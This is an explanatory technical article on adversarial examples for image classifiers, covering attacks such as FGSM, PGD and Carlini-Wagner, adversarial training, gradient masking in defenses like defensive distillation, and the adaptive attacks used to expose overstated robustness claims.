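# Training methods that change gradients to resist adversarial examples, and how their claims fare against adaptive attacks

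## Adversarial examples, attacks and the two gradients involved

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. The alteration can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

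The main defense is adversarial training, in which the trainer makes new adversarial examples at every step and trains the network on them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) calls it arguably the only reliable defense. But it is slow and reduces accuracy on ordinary images, so researchers have looked for training methods that change the gradients the network learns from, without making any adversarial examples. Some networks trained this way withstand standard attacks. However, most attacks search for adversarial examples by following a gradient, and the search can fail either because there are none nearby or because the gradient is useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking.

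### The threat model

Let $x$ be an image with true label $y$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation of the same shape. The image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than $y$ and the size of $\delta$ is at most a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. A norm measures the size of $\delta$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

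On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight of the 255 steps of brightness) and 0.5 in ℓ2. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed 0.3 in ℓ∞ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels square. These budgets are conventions that track human perception only roughly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had been altered within the 8/255 budget and had fooled a strong network. They estimated that about one in ten of these images no longer fit its original label.

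The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class is the image's distance to the boundary. That distance is what robustness means.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defense, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divide attacks more finely by whether they need gradients, the scores for each class, or only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. Any of these attacks can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted at one particular wrong label.

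Evaluators report the outcome of an attack in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021), for example, uses 1,000 correctly classified test images for each experiment. If a network has 90% clean accuracy and an attack makes it misclassify half of the images it had classified correctly, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%.

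### From logits to gradients

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_k$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that lands on the true class:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y.$$

The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others, $m = z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i$. It is negative exactly when the network misclassifies the image. With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin and equals $L=\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

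The loss $L$ of a network with weights $\theta$ has two gradients that matter here. The weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, is the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and training moves the weights against it to reduce the loss. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is the derivative with respect to every pixel, and an attacker moves the image along it to increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network, computes both from the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For class $i$, that derivative is $p_i - 1$ if $i$ is the true class and $p_i$ otherwise. When the network is correct and nearly certain, these values are all close to zero, so both gradients are usually small.

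A training method can double, clip or add noise to the weight gradient without changing the input gradient at that moment. The change affects the attacker only later, through the trained weights. Anyone who claims robustness for such a method therefore needs to explain why altered weight updates should produce a network whose decision boundary lies farther from the data. The usual test of this claim is an attack that uses the input gradient, which the method may have damaged as a side effect.

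### The fast gradient sign method on four pixels

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss according to the gradient at $x$.

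A two-class classifier with four-pixel images is small enough to compute both gradients by hand. The true class's logit is $w\cdot x$, the sum of each pixel times its weight, and the other class's logit is fixed at 0, so the margin is $m=w\cdot x$. With the numbers below, $m=1.2-0.4+1.5-1.4=0.9$, so the classifier is correct and gives the true class a probability of 0.71. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-0.71)=-0.29$. Multiplying this by $w$ gives the input gradient, and multiplying it by $x$ gives the weight gradient.

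| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image $x$ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Weight $w$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Weight gradient | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| Input gradient | −0.58 | +0.29 | −0.87 | +0.58 |
| FGSM image, $\varepsilon=0.15$ | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The new margin is $0.9-0.55+1.05-1.7=-0.3$, so the classifier now gives the wrong answer. The margin fell by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.15\times 8=1.2$. No perturbation of ℓ∞ size at most $\varepsilon$ can lower it further, so FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. The original input's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is $0.9/8$, or about 0.11.

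Multiplying every weight by ten raises the margin to 9 and the probability of the true class to 0.9999. The distance to the boundary is still 0.11 and the same perturbation still fools the classifier, so a large logit margin does not imply robustness. The largest entry of the input gradient shrinks from 0.87 to about 0.004. This does not affect FGSM, which uses only the signs of the entries, as long as the entries do not round to zero.

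Attacking a four-pixel image takes a visible change, but real images have many more pixels. If the average absolute weight is $a$ and there are $n$ pixels, a budget of $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon a n$, so with enough pixels even a tiny budget lowers it a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.25. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since their behavior near each image is largely linear.

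### Projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Deep networks are not exactly linear, and the input gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it after every small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which puts the image back inside the budget after each step. In ℓ∞ this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10 they took steps of 2/255, with seven steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. An attacker can also restart from many random points and keep the worst result for the model.

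"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether PGD was missing stronger adversarial examples by running it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the paper conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the networks tested, which were trained either normally or adversarially, but it gives no guarantee for a network whose training has flattened or scrambled the loss around the data.

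Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class $t$, by minimizing

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the logit of class $t$ rises relative to the others, and stops falling once it leads the largest of them by $\kappa$, a confidence setting they usually left at 0. To keep pixels valid, they wrote each one as $\tfrac12(\tanh u+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1, and let the optimizer Adam adjust $u$ freely. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. They searched for the smallest $c$ that succeeded, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimizer steps in each. For an untargeted attack, the logit margin $m$ can replace the difference inside the outer maximum.

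The attack works on logits, and with them it found adversarial examples for all randomly chosen targets on MNIST. When they put softmax probabilities into the same difference instead, it found them for only 44%. They attribute this to logits changing almost linearly between a clean image and an adversarial one, while probabilities stay flat for most of that distance and then jump. For one objective that passed through the softmax, they measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suits both.

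### An attack that needs no gradient

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues uses only the predicted class, and it starts from the far side of the boundary.

1. Draw random noise images until the classifier gives one a label other than the original's.
2. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
3. If the classifier is still wrong, take a small step toward the original.
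4. Keep the new image if the classifier still gets it wrong; otherwise go back to the previous one and draw again.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. About half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side of the boundary. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary. The attack ends when the steps toward the original input shrink to zero.

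This attack uses no gradients, so a misleading gradient cannot misdirect it, and it still performs well. Measured by median squared ℓ2 distance per pixel, its adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 were closer to the originals than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack ($5.6\times10^{-6}$ against $7.5\times10^{-6}$), though on MNIST they were farther away. On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, it needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image, far more computation than the Carlini-Wagner attack's 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

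### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against it. The trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch, computes the weight gradient at the perturbed images instead of the clean ones, and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem implies that a small step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, so the justification is the empirical finding that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

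The inner attack has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to resist the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

Strong attacks require a lot of computation, since each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass and must wait for the one before. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the common 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best CIFAR-10 network needed 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to reach 74% robust accuracy. Several newer methods reduce the computational burden. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces it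 by 8 to 25% by starting with a period of standard training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports an 8.7-fold reduction compared with the 40-step PGD training usual on MNIST. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) halves training time on Tiny-ImageNet-200, from 230 minutes to 114, by attacking only selected images.

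Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on clean images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, all rated at the 8/255 budget, with standard ones. On average, their clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points below that of a standard network with the same or a similar architecture, and 12.0 points below that of the best standard network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the architecture-matched gap was 17.5 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the list has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

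People want to get robustness by adjusting the weight gradient because this would avoid the extra computation of an inner attack and perhaps the loss of clean accuracy.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at every point within the budget. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the network on the adversarial example. But no attack tests every point, so an attack can fail on an image even when another perturbation within the budget would have worked. The evaluator still counts that image as robust, so the measured accuracy can be too high but not too low. Likewise, the smallest perturbation that an attack finds can be larger than the distance to the boundary, but not smaller.

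The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. That cannot be the true robust accuracy, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform gray, and the classifier has to give all those gray images one label.

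Accuracy sometimes falls much further under an attack designed for a specific defense than under standard attacks. Boytsov and colleagues built a randomized set of networks that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, but only 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget succeeds. For the four-pixel classifier, the proof is one line of arithmetic. Carlini and Wagner noted that it is much harder for deep networks, and that all attempts up to then had needed approximations. Nearly every robustness claim for a deep network therefore rests on failed attacks, and its reliability depends on how hard the attackers tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 study of published defenses, notes that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender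 must show that no attack can succeed.

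## How hidden gradients make a model look robust

Gradient masking means that a model's input gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original inputs. Measured robust accuracy then rises as it would if the model were robust.

Robustness depends on an input's distance to the decision boundary, while the input gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single point. Training can flatten that slope without moving the boundary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that gradient masking may defeat optimization-based attacks without reducing the number of adversarial perturbations.

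*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for models that have no useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Its output jumps from one label to another, so it has no gradient to follow. But an attacker can build a smoothed version of the classifier, find adversarial examples for it, and use them on the original. More generally, an attacker can train a substitute on labels from the target model and use it for a transfer attack.

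*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which found masking in seven of the nine defenses it examined, uses "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defense's design. It describes three kinds:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong. The defense may include a step with no derivative, such as rounding pixels to a few levels, or the computation may be numerically unstable.
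- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that are random at test time. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the classifier then uses another.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, where backpropagation multiplies so many derivatives that the product becomes too small or too large to use.

A training method that alters only weight gradients produces an ordinary network, with no added randomness or rounding at test time. Such a network can still have masked gradients. Its loss surface may slope the wrong way, or training may saturate the network by pushing its outputs or activations to such extremes that their derivatives vanish or round to zero.

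### Multiplying every logit by 100

Multiplying the weights of the four-pixel classifier by ten did not move its boundary. Likewise, multiplying all the logits of any trained network by 100 changes neither its decisions nor any input's distance to the boundary. This only requires multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 100.

The cross-entropy gradient does not stay the same. With two classes and a logit margin of $m$, it is

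$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m.$$

Multiplying the logits by 100 makes $\nabla_x m$ 100 times larger, but it also turns $e^m$ into $e^{100m}$. For an image with a margin of 1, the fraction falls from $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$ to $1/(1+e^{100}) \approx 3.7\times10^{-44}$, and the 100-fold increase in $\nabla_x m$ barely offsets that drop.

| Logit margin $m$ | $1/(1+e^m)$ | In 32-bit arithmetic |
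|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | Accurate |
| 10 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | Accurate enough to use |
| 100 | $3.7\times10^{-44}$ | A crude value or exactly zero, depending on the hardware |
| 1,000 | $5\times10^{-435}$ | Exactly zero |

Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers. The smallest positive one with full precision is about $1.2\times10^{-38}$, and numbers with reduced precision go down to $1.4\times10^{-45}$. The fraction therefore becomes exactly zero at a margin of about 87 on hardware that replaces reduced-precision numbers with zero, and at about 104 on hardware that keeps them.

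Zeros can appear much earlier, because software often computes the derivative for the true class's logit as the probability minus 1. At a margin of about 17, the probability rounds to 1, so the difference is exactly zero. In the previous section's four-pixel classifier, the other class's logit is constant, so every entry of the gradient is a multiple of this derivative. Multiplying the classifier's weights by 100 raises the margin from 0.9 to 90 and gives a blank gradient, meaning that every entry is exactly zero. The earlier perturbation of 0.15 still fools the classifier.

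FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does not stop them. If the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and FGSM returns the original image. PGD does not move either, unless its random start lands somewhere with a nonzero gradient. Attacks that use the gradient's size can start to fail well before it reaches zero.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on a published CIFAR-10 defense, after dividing the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits doesn't change the network's decisions, but this alone gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and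 Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) likewise found that accuracy under PGD changed markedly when the logits were multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000.

Attackers can avoid the problem by using a quantity that ignores the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, as a loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the logit margin. If all logits grow 100-fold, the numerator and denominator grow together and the ratio does not change.

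An earlier attack by the same researchers, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), estimates the distance to the boundary directly. It divides the gap between two logits by the size of that gap's gradient, so the scale cancels here too. For the four-pixel classifier, the estimate is $0.9/8$, as in the previous section, or equivalently $90/800$ after multiplying the logits by 100.

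Rounding can corrupt cross-entropy gradients even before they become exactly zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that the relative error depends on the gap between the two largest logits. They divide all logits by that gap at each step, treating the gap as a constant, and then multiply by a factor that keeps the error small. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin.

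### Defensive distillation

A well-known defense ran into this problem by raising the logits during training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, which adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

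1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. An image of a 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

In the paper's tests, the defense reduced the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the other. Input gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$, which the paper presented as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

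Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler explanation. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to fit the same labels. On their own distilled network for MNIST, the sum of the absolute logits averaged 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. The last step of defensive distillation sets the temperature back to 1, so the softmax no longer divides these logits. This has the same effect as multiplying the logits by 100 in the thought experiment. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) says this step is meant to increase the network's confidence.

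The attack that had failed changes a few pixels at a time, choosing them by their effect on the logits. It gives equal weight to changes in all logits, even though raising one from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes, causing the attack to reject useful pixels. Using probabilities instead of logits avoids this problem, but then the gradients vanish.

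Carlini and Wagner therefore used probabilities and divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax. With these changes and a slightly different rule for choosing pixels, they made the distilled network give a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded against an ordinary network on 86% of images and had to change more pixels.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced stronger attacks that succeeded on every image. For randomly chosen target classes, the average ℓ2 perturbation on MNIST was 2.2 for distilled networks and 1.76 for ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60 for distilled networks and 0.33 for ordinary ones. Distillation may therefore have moved the decision boundary somewhat, but far less than the originally reported drop in attack success from 95.89% to 0.45% suggests.

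Carlini and Wagner report one result that does not fit this account neatly. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the logits were divided by $T$, and they could not explain why. FGSM does work on such networks when the gradient comes from another model. Papernot and colleagues trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The networks resisted FGSM computed on their own gradients, but FGSM computed on an undistilled substitute succeeded against them at every temperature. Adversarial examples therefore existed one step away from the image, but the distilled network's own gradient did not point to them.

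### Saturated networks

Extreme values inside a network can hide gradients too. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) trains networks to produce such values deliberately. Biological neurons often behave like switches, either far below their threshold or far above it, and the idea was that small input changes would have trouble propagating through a network whose units did the same. A penalty in the training loss pushes every unit toward the flat parts of its activation function. A sigmoid unit is flat where its output is close to 0 or 1, and a ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(0,h)$, is flat for every negative $h$. The weight of the penalty starts at zero and rises slowly during training.

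On MNIST, with an FGSM budget of 0.25, a saturated network with sigmoid units kept 94.43% accuracy, compared with 81.71% for a version trained on FGSM examples and 0% for the ordinary version. Iterative attacks also did badly. The optimizer Adam did not fool the saturated network in 30 million steps for some pairs of digits, such as turning a 3 into a 7. In most cases, 1,000 steps of L-BFGS, a method that also estimates curvature, failed too.

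To find the reason, Nayebi and Ganguli moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another. The saturated network's output barely changed for long stretches and then switched abruptly. They took this flatness as a likely source of robustness. It does hinder an attacker who follows gradients, but the multiplication by 100 also produces flat stretches with abrupt switches between them. The flatness doesn't show how small a change in the worst direction would switch the output.

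Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated networks with the same penalty and examined the gradients. For 97.9% of the images, the gradient was zero everywhere, so FGSM had not changed those images. More than 98.2% of all gradient entries were exactly zero. The rest were 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network and may have been rounding errors.

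To fix this, they computed the gradient on a slightly different network. They reduced the gain of the sigmoid units (the factor that multiplies each unit's input), which hardly changes activations close to 0 or 1 but brings their derivatives back into a range the computer can handle. In the ReLU network, the softmax was the saturated part, so they scaled down the last layer instead. They then ran ordinary FGSM with these gradients and tested the images on the original saturated networks.

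| Accuracy of the saturated network | Clean images | FGSM, original gradient | FGSM, stable gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU units | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and acknowledged that they could not be certain their attack would work on the networks Nayebi and Ganguli had trained. But their own networks matched the published ones in clean accuracy, apparent robustness and the general shape of the weights and activations. Anyone claiming robustness then had to show that the original results had a different cause.

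### Warning signs and their limits

Brendel and Bethge found the problem by looking at the gradients. Often an evaluation already contains hints in its attack results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker has strictly more information, so the extra information, mainly the gradient, must be misleading.
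3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not always succeed. An attacker who can change an image into any other image can always get a wrong label.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. A useful gradient should beat blind guessing.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate. Every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one.

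The second sign appears in the work that introduced the term. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10% of images with the network's own gradients and on 39% with a substitute network's gradients. After training with a budget of 0.3, the two rates were 0.9% and 1.3%, so the second network's resistance to FGSM did not depend on hidden gradients. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) diagnosed masking in two published defenses, CAAA and SODEF, because gradient-free attacks were stronger against them than white-box AutoAttack.

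Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing gradient and gradient-free attacks image by image as well as on average. There should be very few images on which a gradient attack fails and a gradient-free one succeeds. They also recommend using at least one attack that needs only the predicted class, such as the Boundary Attack, because some defenses distort the scores that other gradient-free attacks need. These attacks also have weaknesses, and the ones available in 2019 did poorly against randomized models.

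A model can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. The 2018 paper warned that the signs might not cover every case, but many later papers took their absence as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which masks gradients but shows none of the signs. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or activations every time the network runs, learns how much noise to add, and combines this with adversarial training.

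Popovic and colleagues attacked networks that combine adversarial training with random noise. They used ordinary PGD, which takes the gradient from a single random draw, and PGD with the gradient averaged over 25 draws, which cancels much of the noise. On a ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255, adversarial training without noise gave 50.9% robust accuracy. With noise in the weights, robust accuracy was 60.6% under ordinary PGD but 44.5% under PGD with averaged gradients. In all 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise they tested, the noise appeared to help against ordinary PGD but hurt when they averaged the gradients.

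Masking in this case added about ten points to the apparent robustness of a network that adversarial training had already made fairly robust, so a network's apparent robustness can be partly real and partly due to masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree. It criticizes checklists because their yes-or-no answers reveal little about the loss surface, and proposes several numerical measures instead.

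### Blank gradients without a defense

Gradient masking can occur even in a model with no defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that the networks made their predictions with almost 100% confidence. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD. For a linear classifier trained the same way, none of the images did.

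They traced the zeros to the softmax by working through the arithmetic for two similar-looking marks. For one, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of about 98. The probability of the wrong class should have been about $3\times10^{-43}$ but came out as zero, and the gradient was zero too. For the other, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, the probability of the wrong class was $1.3\times10^{-16}$, and the gradient was not zero. The software's default settings can make the problem worse because they use an even less precise number format for some operations to save time.

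The team then compared two versions of a strong PGD variant. One used cross-entropy and the other used the numerator of the DLR loss, which for two classes is the negative logit margin. The network had correctly classified all 1,000 images used in this test.

| ResNet-20 trained on | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
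| Clear and ambiguous marks | Logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | Logit margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy rows show two of the warning signs. The first network's robust accuracy rises as the perturbation budget grows, and both networks' robust accuracy stays far above zero at a budget of 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image.

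The first network has adversarial examples within 4/255 of every test image. The second appears to be robust at small budgets, since even the attack on the logit margin found almost nothing up to 16/255. Its gradients were also blank, so its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack would have been 100% whether or not adversarial examples existed. Any training method that keeps increasing the margin on images the network already classifies correctly can produce blank gradients. BANG, which rescales each example's gradient within a batch, also produces them.

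## Adaptive attacks and what they found

An attacker who knows why a network's gradients are useless can often get around the problem, as Brendel and Bethge did with saturated networks. An attack designed this way to defeat a particular defense is called an adaptive attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner have the attacker design the attack after the defense is completely specified, using any knowledge of the defense and staying within the threat model. If the defense later changes, the attacker must adapt the attack to the new version.

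They also object to limits on the attacker's computing time. If fooling one network takes a second and fooling another takes ten, the second is not necessarily more robust, because its adversarial examples may be just as close to the original inputs.

### Building an attack

The attacker starts with a standard attack such as PGD and finds out why it fails by inspecting the logits, the input gradient and the loss after each step. A logit margin in the hundreds suggests that the softmax has made the gradient vanish. A loss that jumps up and down suggests a jagged loss surface, and a loss that is still rising at the last step means that the attack stopped too early. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent, since a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails.

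Then the attacker chooses a loss. Tramèr and colleagues want it to be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes for a stronger attack. Cross-entropy does not quite meet that standard when there are more than two classes. Suppose one perturbation makes the network assign 45% to the true class and 50% and 5% to two others, so the network is wrong and the loss is 0.80. Another perturbation changes these probabilities to 40%, 30% and 30%, so the network is right even though the loss is higher, at 0.92. The logit margin ranks the two perturbations correctly because it is negative only for the first. The attacker can also target each wrong class in turn and keep any success, which is called a multi-targeted attack.

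If the gradient is missing or misleading, the attacker has to replace it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a method for this called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Say a defense applies a step $h$ with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, before the classifier $f$. The attacker runs the whole defense unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker uses the derivative of a smooth function that resembles $h$. If $h$ barely changes the image, the identity function will do:

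$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=h(x)}.$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but usually good enough over many steps. Using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes worked much less well, or not at all.

For a defense with random parts, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, as Popovic and colleagues did. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker can also do without backpropagation and estimate the slope of the loss in a direction $v$ from two evaluations:

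$$\frac{L(x+sv)-L(x-sv)}{2s}.$$

This works even when the network's designer rounds the logits to very fine steps. Rounding makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere, but two points far enough apart still have different losses.

k-Winners-Take-All is an activation function that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its designers wanted tiny changes in the input to make the network's output jump, so that gradients would be useless to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues had to estimate the average gradient over a wider area around each image, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies. On CIFAR-10, their attack reduced robust accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0% with ordinary training, and from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training.

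Finally, the attacker checks the result with attacks that do not use the network's own gradient. If the Boundary Attack or a transfer attack fools the network on images where the adaptive attack failed, the adaptive attack needs improvement. But Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

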